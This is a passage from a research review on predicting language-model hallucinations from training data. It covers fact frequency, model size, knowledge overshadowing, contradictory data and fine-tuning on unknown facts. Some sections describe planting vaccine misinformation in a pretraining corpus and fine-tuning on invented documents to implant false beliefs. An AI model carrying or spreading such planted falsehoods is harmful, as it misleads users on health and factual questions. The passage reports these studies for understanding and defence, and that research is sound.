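More recently, Lu and Zhang (2026) varied the number of exposures directly in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They inserted between 1 and 256 biographies of each of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text, then trained a model with about 42 million parameters on the mixture. The model rarely learned facts that it saw eight times or fewer, and its recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, all the biographies together would fill only one or two percent of the model's capacity, so it missed the rare facts because it had too few exposures to them, not because it lacked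 room.

The number format used in training also affects how many facts a model learns. Developers can save computation by rounding numbers in the model's calculations to 4 bits instead of the usual 16. On the web mixture, Lu and Zhang found that a 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, so 30 statements of a fact had about the same effect as 20 in a 16-bit model. Developers would hardly notice this from the validation loss, the usual measure of progress, which differed by only 2%. That loss averages the penalty over all tokens in held-out text, and rare facts account for very few of them. A forecaster who calibrates on 16-bit models should therefore expect more missing facts from a 4-bit model of the same size.

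The range of 10 to 100 exposures may not hold for larger models, or for runs of trillions of tokens in which exposures are much further apart. Spacing matters because models forget. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with made-up facts in which each exposure slightly raised the probability of the right answer, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reports that models memorize text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, and that later data gradually displace earlier data. Two facts with 50 exposures each may therefore have different chances of recall if one appears throughout training and the other only in an early batch.

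*Facts in Stats* cites evidence that a model must be trained on a fact in different wordings to recall it reliably, so a hundred passes over one sentence may produce less reliable recall than one pass over a hundred differently worded sentences. The Knowledge Graph experiment would not have detected this difference, because its test prompts had the same format as its training data.

### A formula for size and frequency

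Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million publications, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. SourceVerify, an automatic service, checked the 8,913 references the models produced. The main analysis uses only 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Some of the other models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and some have undisclosed sizes.

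The reasoning behind the formula treats recall as a problem of signal and noise. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it has to fit in far more concepts than there are dimensions. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so recalling one concept also picks up traces of others. Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% for a million. This overlap is the noise, and it shrinks as models grow. The signal is the strength with which the model has stored the concept, which grows with the concept's frequency. If the model recalls a concept when the signal exceeds the noise, and both follow power laws, recall depends on a weighted sum of two logarithms. Smith and colleagues convert this sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

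quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19.

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. The paper does not state the unit of P, but it must be billions. If P were the raw parameter count, the formula would give a 70-billion-parameter model an almost perfect score on every topic.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 publications, z is 2.73 + 2.30 − 5.19 = −0.16, which gives a quality of 0.46. The table lists other values.

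| Parameters | Quality at 100 publications | Quality at 100,000 publications | Publications needed for a quality of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.17 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.46 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.72 | about 800 |

A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to z, and a tenfold increase in publications adds only 0.46. Making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the publications by about 1,650. Fact frequency probably matters more than this comparison suggests, because many additional papers add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

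Quality is the product of two scores, authenticity and relevance, so it does not equal one minus the hallucination rate. Authenticity compares a reference's title, identifier, authors, year and venue with a real record, with credit for each match and a deduction for each contradiction. A reference to a real paper that gets only the year wrong scores 0.70, although the reference as a whole is false. Relevance is 1, 0.5 or 0, so an accurate reference that only partly fits the topic has a quality of 0.5 without any hallucination. Llama 3.1 405B had an average quality of 0.64, but SourceVerify fully verified 72% of its references and could not verify 13%. The prompt required ten references and nothing else, so the scores are also weak evidence of how often the models would have abstained.

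The test also didn't specify which papers to cite, so the models presumably cited the ones they had memorized best. Fixed questions about particular papers would probably produce lower scores.

### How well the formula predicts

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of publications adds 18 percentage points. Quality rose with the number of publications in 37 of the 38 models. The papers that the models recalled correctly also fit the explanation, since the larger version of Llama 3.1 also recalled less famous papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

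Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. Smith and colleagues write that average quality differs by up to 0.23 between models of equal size, but their table shows a difference of 0.27 between Llama 3.1 8B (0.32) and Qwen3 8B (0.05). The formula predicts about 0.17 for both, averaged over the 24 topics.

A forecaster who already has a small model from the same family can try to correct for this by keeping the two slopes and adjusting the constant, but one small model is evidently not enough to support a forecast for a model fifty times its size. Changing the constant from −5.19 to −4.27 gives the right average for Llama 3.1 8B. The adjusted formula then predicts 0.63 for the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.61, but 0.83 for the 405-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.64. That model was a base model, which may explain part of the shortfall, but a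 fine-tuned version still reached only 0.70.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is another test of the formula, because it is a mixture of experts and was not used in the fit. For its 1,600 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.91 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.56 on rural school dropout. The model scored 0.90 and 0.43, so the prediction was accurate for the common topic and too high for the rare one.

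Predictions for rare topics and very large models are the least reliable. Smith and colleagues estimate that a quality of 0.90 on the topic with 32 publications would require about 50 trillion parameters, but their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. A quality of 0.90 requires z to be 2.20, so log₁₀ P must be (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69) ÷ 1.48, or about 4.52. Rounding could raise the result to about 35 trillion but not to 50 trillion. Either number is a long extrapolation from a fit whose largest model had 405 billion parameters. In practice, size alone is not a reliable way to fix errors about very obscure topics.

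The study is also observational. Smith and colleagues did not know what was in the models' training data and could not change it, so they used publications as a proxy for frequency, and the apparent effect of size may reflect better data or longer training. Experiments that change the data support a causal effect of frequency. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted 2,048 invented facts into pretraining data at different rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of insertions. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it and removing them consistently hindered learning, though neither guaranteed the result for a particular fact. These experiments confirm the direction of the effect, but not the coefficients 1.48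 and 0.46, which come from scholarly references and may not apply to other facts.

One of the researchers, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in its reputation. The other four carried out the human evaluation of the service, which excluded his ratings. SourceVerify's results matched the human judgments 94.4% of the time, and every disagreement was about a real paper that it had failed to confirm. Such mistakes would make the models' scores slightly too low.

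### Size and knowledge in a separate test

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how model size affects accuracy on a different set of facts. The benchmark has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the year an institution was founded or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy.

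The gain from a larger model depended heavily on how obscure the facts were. A tenfold increase in size added about 7 points on the easiest questions, 30 on medium-difficulty questions and 2 on the hardest. A logistic curve produces the same pattern because it is steepest in the middle, where a model knows about half of the facts. Applying the average gain of 16 points to a benchmark of very obscure facts would greatly overestimate the improvement.

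The 91% partly reflects how Li built the test. Li used six models of increasing size to determine the difficulty of each question, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This filter removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes evidence against the effect of size. Li also left some models out of the fit, including those that refused to answer unusually often.

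Li also tested whether factual accuracy at a given model size has improved over time. In 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning has improved much faster, so that a recent small model can match an older one many times its size. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The result suggests that measurements from older models remain a fair guide to the factual accuracy of a new model of the same size.

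For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for the number used for each token. Smith and colleagues also found that these models fit the general trend when size was measured by total parameters, so a forecast should use the total.

Abstention distorts such measurements. Li gives no credit for "I don't know", so a more cautious model appears to know less. Scores fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for Opus 4.7 and 61.9% for Opus 4.8, while refusals became more frequent. Li attributes the decline mainly to caution. A forecaster estimating how size affects missing knowledge would do better to compare models that abstain about equally often, or to use a prompt that requires an answer.

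### Size and guessing

Making a model larger does much less to stop it from guessing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) isolates guessing by using prompts for code that nobody can write correctly. Some prompts request something theoretically impossible, and others refer to a plausible software package that does not exist. No stored fact can supply a right answer, so the model has to recognize the problem and object.

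The hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. On plausible but nonexistent items, it fell only from 88% to 61%, and the largest models still hallucinated on 85% of the prompts about packages for two popular programming languages. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training method and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of all prompts. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no better on plausible items (80% against 79%).

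A forecaster can use model size to adjust accuracy in the equation for the error share, but should not assume that the guessing rate will fall as models grow. Some errors become more common in larger models, including those in which the model gives a common fact instead of a rarer one with similar wording.

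## Accounting for competing and false statements in the data

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the right answer appears many times in its training data. This can happen because a similar fact appears far more often or because a falsehood is repeated. A forecaster who counts only statements of the right answer will miss both kinds of error.

### How a common fact displaces a rarer one

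In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that named North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, when asked for a famous singer in that country. They argue that the common association between North Korea and Kim outweighed the word "singer". They use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a common fact displaces a rarer, similarly worded one.

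A competing statement can displace a fact even when the fact is not rare in the training data. The fact might appear 1,000 times, which is often sufficient for a large model to learn it, while the competing statement appears 100,000 times. Anyone predicting hallucination therefore has to count both.

Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in other models. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. OLMo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in a list of outstanding female AI scientists. The researchers searched OLMo's open training corpus and found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. But the list also included Fei-Fei Li, so the search evidently missed some text about women in the field.

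One can check for overshadowing in a trained model by deleting a word from the prompt. If removing "singer" barely changes the probabilities of the possible answers, the word had little influence. Zhang and colleagues also use this comparison to correct answers, by favouring those that the word makes more likely. On one set of questions about dates, the correction raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0%. Both the check and the correction require a trained model, so they can't predict hallucinations before training.

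### The log-linear law

For the forecast, Zhang and colleagues built groups of statements that share part of their wording but lead to two different answers, one common and one rarer. One of their illustrations pairs "Happy New Year" with "Happy Groundhog Day". The shared part is "Happy", the distinctive parts are "New" and "Groundhog", and the answers are "Year" and "Day". They define three quantities:

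relative popularity P = statements with the common answer ÷ statements with the rarer answer

relative length L = (shared tokens + distinctive tokens) ÷ distinctive tokens

relative hallucination rate R = share of rarer-fact prompts that get the common answer ÷ share of common-fact prompts that get the common answer

The prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared words and one distinctive word, so its relative length is 7. If a model gives the common answer to 27% of prompts about the rarer fact and to 90% of prompts about the common one, R is the first rate divided by the second, or 30%. Without the division, a model that had learned neither fact would appear to have no overshadowing problem.

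The law consists of three formulas, where S is the model's number of parameters:

R(P) = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

R(L) = β × log(L ÷ L₀)

R(S) = γ × log(S ÷ S₀)

The other symbols are constants, which have to come from measurements. According to these formulas, each tenfold increase in popularity, length or model size adds a fixed number of percentage points to R. Each formula describes the effect of changing one quantity while the other two stay the same, so a forecaster can't simply add the three results.

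To find these relationships, Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. This let them set every ratio exactly and kept the models from guessing an answer from its meaning. Relative popularity ranged from 2 to 100, relative length from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Relative popularity and relative length were each set to 5 when not being varied.

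Two details of the experiment are unclear. The paper's text gives the size of the synthetic dataset as 19.6 million tokens, but a table gives 1.96 million. The paper's description of the dataset implies about 3.9 million if each distinctive part and each answer is one token long, which is closer to the smaller figure but matches neither. The main text says that the researchers trained every model from scratch, but the appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the synthetic data. Some of the larger models may therefore have started with knowledge from earlier training.

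Zhang and colleagues then tested the law on models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. In one example, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the model had to say where an event happened. Other tasks covered dates, gender, negation, arithmetic and logic. The law's predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so a prediction for a measured rate of 50% would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

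In the Dubai example, a relative popularity of 5 means that five different events share one location, not that the data state one fact five times as often as another. The model is learning a general pattern with an exception, like a child who says "goed" instead of "went". The law is therefore better evidence about questions whose wording usually leads to one answer than about two facts stated with different frequencies.

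### Using the law to predict a higher ratio

Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a model on data in which one answer is 100 times as common as another. It first fine-tunes the model on two small datasets with ratios of 2 and 10, and measures relative hallucination rates of 20% and 34%. These numbers and the constants derived from them are invented for illustration.

With logarithms to base 10, the slope is

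α = (34 − 20) ÷ (log 10 − log 2) = 14 ÷ 0.70 = 20 percentage points.

The formula gives 20% at a ratio of 2, so log(2 ÷ P₀) must be 1, and P₀ is 0.2. The prediction for a ratio of 100 is then

R(100) = 20 × log(100 ÷ 0.2) = 20 × 2.70 = 54%.

To convert this into a rate of wrong answers, the company also has to estimate how well the model will recall the common fact. If it expects 90% recall, it should expect the model to give the common answer to about 49% of prompts about the rarer fact, since 0.54 × 0.90 = 0.49. The remaining prompts may get the right answer, another wrong answer or an abstention, and the law does not predict the proportions.

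The formula cannot hold at ratios above 20,000, where these constants would put R over 100%. Ratios that high are common in web text, but Zhang and colleagues tested none above 100. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely. The law is most useful before fine-tuning, when a developer can count the examples in the dataset and run small tests.

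Zhang and colleagues support the law with a mathematical argument that the limit on a model's error for the common answer tightens as P and L increase. This helps explain why the model applies the common pattern so readily. But the limit applies only to prompts about the common fact, so it doesn't prove that errors on the rarer fact must rise, let alone logarithmically.

### Why larger models can recall more and overshadow more

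The formula for size is compatible with the evidence that larger models know more, though the two appear to conflict. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that recall improves with size, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that larger models overshadow more. These results concern different quantities, so both can be true of the same models, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
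|---|---|---|
| Common-fact prompts that get the common answer | 40% | 90% |
| Rarer-fact prompts that get the common answer | 12% | 36% |
| Rarer-fact prompts that get the right answer | 5% | 45% |
| Relative hallucination rate | 30% | 40% |

The larger model recalls the rarer fact nine times as often, but it also gives the common answer instead three times as often. Both increases are possible because the smaller model gave neither answer to most of these prompts. The relative hallucination rate also covers only prompts the researchers built to have a strong competitor. Many questions in an ordinary benchmark have no such competitor, so the law does not imply that a larger model will make more errors overall.

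The effect of size may also depend on when training stops. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sequences and measured R after each pass through the data. R often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models started overshadowing earlier but recovered faster.

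Huang and colleagues explain this by how the training loss changes. At first, most of the loss comes from the common statements, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those. Once the model has learned them, the rarer statements account for more of the remaining loss, and the model starts to learn those too. They suggest that overshadowing persists in real models because the training data contain too many rare facts for the model to learn them all.

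This recovery is hard to reconcile with the law, because Zhang and colleagues report training their models until the loss stopped improving and still finding substantial overshadowing. Huang and colleagues also found faster recovery at higher popularity ratios, where the law predicts more overshadowing. This second difference may arise because they kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left room for fewer rare facts. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per statement, there would be about 72,000 rare facts at a ratio of 5 but only about 4,300 at a ratio of 100, which a model can learn much sooner.

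No study appears to have measured both effects of size on the same real facts. Huang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used random tokens. A forecaster can assume that accuracy rises with model size, as in the previous section, but should separately test questions whose correct answers have strong competitors in the data.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that larger models in the Qwen3 family began their answers more accurately than smaller ones, but their accuracy declined faster as the answers continued. This suggests that a forecast should also specify the length of the answers, although the result does not test overshadowing.

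### How uneven data affect learning

The popularity of some facts can also help a model learn others. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, mostly with about 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. They tested the models on new wordings, so a model could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each answer was, such as the share of people who attended each university. Their accuracy about individuals then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They learned which facts belonged to whom only in the third phase.

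During the middle phase, the models developed a way to use a person's name to retrieve an answer. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues took a trained model's attention patterns, which determine how it combines information from different words, and copied them into a new model. The new model skipped the middle phase when the patterns came from a model that had already finished it.

The middle phase was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others. The researchers made each person's frequency proportional to 1/rankᵃ, where rank 1 is the most common person and a = 0 makes everyone equally common. The middle phase was shortest when a was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. Frequent examples of a few people help a model learn how to retrieve facts, and it can then use the same method for everyone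 else.

In the third phase, however, uneven data slow learning because some people appear very rarely. The distribution that produces the most knowledge therefore depends on how long training lasts. Uneven data help most when training is short or there are many people, since the middle phase would otherwise take up much of the training. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better.

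During the middle phase in the same experiments, a model's predictions about people absent from its training data matched the overall frequencies of the answers. When the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to give high probabilities to wrong answers about these absent people.

Zucchet and colleagues call only these overconfident predictions hallucinations. Under the broader definition used here, a model in the middle phase would also hallucinate if it had to state a birthday, because it would pick a date almost at random. The third phase differs in the model's confidence, which was still lower for unseen people than for those in the training data. Confidence might therefore help a model decide when to abstain, but it would not separate the two groups perfectly.

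### When the training data contradict themselves

The minimum error rates calculated from the singleton rate assume that all training statements are true. Real corpora contain errors and contradictions, and their effect depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared with two worked solutions, one right and one wrong. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

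Krestnikov measured the model's preference by adding up the probability it gave to every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

share for the right solution = P(right) ÷ [P(right) + total P(wrong)].

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. Comparing the right solution with only one wrong solution would be misleading. If a model assigns a probability of 50% to the right solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the right solution is more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable.

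The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the right solution a share of 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The latter share was slightly closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Smaller models showed no preference for the right solution even with random errors, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in the data.

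Consistency does not fully determine the result. In a separate experiment at the same model size, the right solution had a share of 55.6% when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem. The maths problems also differ from arbitrary facts because a model can learn the rules that produce right solutions.

The results still suggest that a thousand copies of one misconception do more harm than a thousand unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov connects these results with TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which models repeat common falsehoods. The pretraining objective does not reward truth as such, so if most documents about a subject repeat the same misconception, a model can predict the next document well by repeating it too.

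### How much false data it takes

Alber and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used training corpus. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 10% of a model's answers were harmful before the change, a relative increase would bring the rate to about 10.5%, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 14.8%.

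A forecaster should measure false statements as a share of the statements about the same claim. A dose of 0.001% sounds tiny because it is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. Suppose 500 documents correctly address a particular claim about a vaccine. If all 2,000 false articles repeated the opposite claim, they would outnumber the correct documents by four to one. If they covered 100 claims equally, there would be only 20 articles for each.

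*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks to health systems, warns that standard tests can fail to distinguish models with corrupted training data from sound ones. The change that Alber and colleagues found would barely affect the score on a benchmark with one vaccine question in a thousand.

Training on many more false documents can make a model use a false claim as it would use ordinary knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims. The invented documents included imitations of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and this variety helped the model apply a claim in new situations.

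The tests included indirect tasks as well as asking the model to repeat the claim. For the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Most of the plausible falsehoods influenced the model's answers to such indirect tasks. The model also usually maintained them when instructed to reason from first principles and when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. In the model's internal activations, these falsehoods resembled true statements.

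Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Its pretraining data presumably contained much text about the correct law. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models resolve contradictions partly by how often each claim appears and partly by how trustworthy its sources seem. Their main experiments show how firmly a model can learn a falsehood, but they used 40,000 documents, far more than most misconceptions would need to outnumber the truth on an obscure subject.

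### Telling a learned falsehood from an invented answer

A language model can hallucinate because it accurately learned a common falsehood from its training data, or because it lacked information and invented an answer, such as a stranger's birthday. These errors have different remedies. Training the model to abstain when it lacks information may prevent the invented birthday. It is less likely to prevent the common falsehood, because the model has stored an answer and may have no internal sign that it is wrong. To fix that error, a developer would have to remove false documents from the training data or add correct ones.

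Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help distinguish a learned falsehood from a guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it had not stored one. A learned falsehood should produce the same wrong answer more consistently. But overshadowing and overconfident guessing can also produce a consistent wrong answer, so consistency does not prove that the corpus contains a falsehood.

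| Cause of the wrong answer | What the corpus contains | What the forecaster should count |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | few or no statements of the right answer | statements of the right answer |
| Overshadowing | the right answer, and many more true statements of a similar fact | statements of both facts |
| Learned falsehood | many statements of the wrong answer | statements supporting each answer to the same question |

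Counting the documents that mention two terms together cannot show whether those documents support a false claim. "Vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" both mention vaccines and autism, so a simple count would treat the correction as support for the falsehood. Likewise, many documents mention both Kim Jong Un and North Korea without calling Kim a singer.

The singleton rate can fall even when errors become more likely. Suppose a corpus has a million statements, of which 200,000 are singletons, a rate of 20%. Adding 50,000 statements that repeat a few falsehoods adds no singletons, so the rate falls to about 19%. The predicted error rate also falls slightly, although a model trained on the new corpus will probably make more errors.

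To account for competing and false statements, a forecaster can sample questions, retrieve passages about each, and have a language model record which answer each passage supports. Gu and colleagues used a similar check to confirm that passages answered a question, but the forecaster's check would also have to recognize when a passage denies an answer and record wrong answers. Where passages supporting a wrong answer clearly outnumber those supporting the right one, the forecaster should expect the model being forecast to give the wrong answer and rarely abstain, even if it usually abstains on facts it has never seen.

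## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People or other models write the responses in fine-tuning data, and some of these responses contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. For example, the answer to a training question might be that a small company opened in 1987, when the model has never seen the company's opening date. Enough examples like this might teach the model to give a specific answer whether or not it knows one. By 2023, several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had suggested this as a cause of hallucination.

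Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model forget old ones, because learning changes parameters that already store other information. Forgetting changes the error share by lowering accuracy, while learned guessing changes it by raising the guessing rate, so the difference matters for forecasting.

### Sorting examples by what the model already knows

To estimate either effect, a forecaster has to find out which fine-tuning examples are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this by collecting 170 answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning. They used ten prompts per question, each beginning with four similar questions and their answers, and recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four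 categories.

| Category | Ten most likely answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of the question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

The predictor is the share of fine-tuning examples in the Unknown category. The sorting seems reliable, since fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. It slightly overstates how much the model does not know, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. Of 100 non-matching answers the researchers read, 90 were wrong and the others were paraphrases or differed in their level of detail.

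Sorting the whole dataset required more than 15 million answers. Showing the model the right answer and asking whether it is true takes less computation, but this method identified unknown facts less accurately in a preliminary comparison.

### The first controlled experiment

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on sets of about 6,000 questions covering 12 types of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. The sets were the same size, but their share of Unknown examples ranged from 0% to 100%. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so fine-tuning could not have supplied the answers. A drop in accuracy therefore meant the model was failing on facts it had known before fine-tuning.

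The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to reproduce known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy.

After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, and the unknown examples had become harmful. When half the training examples were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on the HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

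The researchers fitted a straight-line relation to results from all the mixtures and stages of training:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by all examples in the set, and U is the same for unknown examples. The relation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. On seven types of fact that did not appear in the fine-tuning data, the effects were smaller but had the same signs:

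accuracy (%) = 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U.

Learning where an unfamiliar place is located therefore made the model slightly worse at naming the founder of an unrelated organization.

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mostly because of gains on test questions that the starting model had answered inconsistently. Filtering should therefore remove unknown facts but keep those the model knows imperfectly.

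### Comparing 5% and 50% unknown facts

Suppose a developer has to choose between two sets of 6,000 questions. One contains 300 unknown facts (5%) and the other 3,000 (50%). If training continues until the model has learned every example, the published relations give these predictions:

| | 5% unknown | 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| U | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on the same types of fact | 43.4% | 36.4% |
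| Error share, if the model never abstains | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy on other types of fact | 39.1% | 36.3% |

Most errors in both columns concern facts the starting model did not know. The choice of dataset accounts for the 7-percentage-point difference, with 3.3 points coming from fewer known examples and 3.7 from more unknown ones.

This forecast is only rough. When 50% of the examples were unknown, measured accuracy was 38.8%, which is 2.4 points above the formula's prediction. At 100% unknown, the formula predicts 28.6%, which is 2.8 points too high. Accuracy therefore fell more steeply between 50% and 100% unknown than the formula's straight line predicts. The formula also underestimates the benefit of stopping early. With half the examples unknown, the highest accuracy it can predict is 40.6%, for a model that learns every known example and no unknown ones, but the measured figure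 was 43.0%. Another developer could use the same form of equation but should refit the coefficients with a few short runs, because these come from a single model.

### The labels on unfamiliar examples

The model answered every question throughout these runs, so its guessing rate could not rise, and the loss of accuracy does not show that it learned to guess. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate forgetting from other reasons the model might fail on a known fact.

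They ran one experiment in which the guessing rate could change. In the set in which half the questions were unknown, they replaced the answer to each unknown question with "I don't know". The table shows their results at the early stopping point, converted into shares of all test questions.

| Label on unknown examples | Right | False | Abstentions | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
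| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% | 35% |

The new labels cut false answers by more than half but also lowered accuracy by about 7 points. They also seem to have prevented most of the later damage. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and it answered only slightly fewer questions than before.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for the effect of labels in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model cannot work out the answer to a training question, it can still reduce its penalty by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The researchers call an answer produced this way an intelligent "blind guess", and propose that the model makes the same kind of guess whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

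Multiple-choice questions make the idea easy to test. Suppose the correct answer is B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has an average penalty of ln 4, or 1.39, on these questions. Giving half to B and half to C lowers the penalty to ln 2, or 0.69, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data with this pattern, while keeping the labels on familiar questions evenly spread. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was. When the labels on unfamiliar training questions were evenly spread instead, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

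They found the same with trivia questions. A model trained to give the true answer to every question gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. A third model, trained on equally many "I don't know" labels assigned regardless of familiarity, abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Adding abstentions to a dataset is therefore not enough, because the model learns when to abstain based on which questions are labeled "I don't know". Reinforcement learning, with rewards in place of labels, gave similar results.

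A forecaster should therefore record both the share of unfamiliar examples and how they are labelled. Two datasets in which the model doesn't know the answers to 30% of the questions could produce very different guessing rates if one labels those questions with answers and the other with abstentions.

### The case for forgetting

The loss of accuracy has since appeared in other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended at 85–86% with unknown facts and 95–97% without. Accuracy fell more, by 18 to 21 points, on facts that the models had known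 less firmly.

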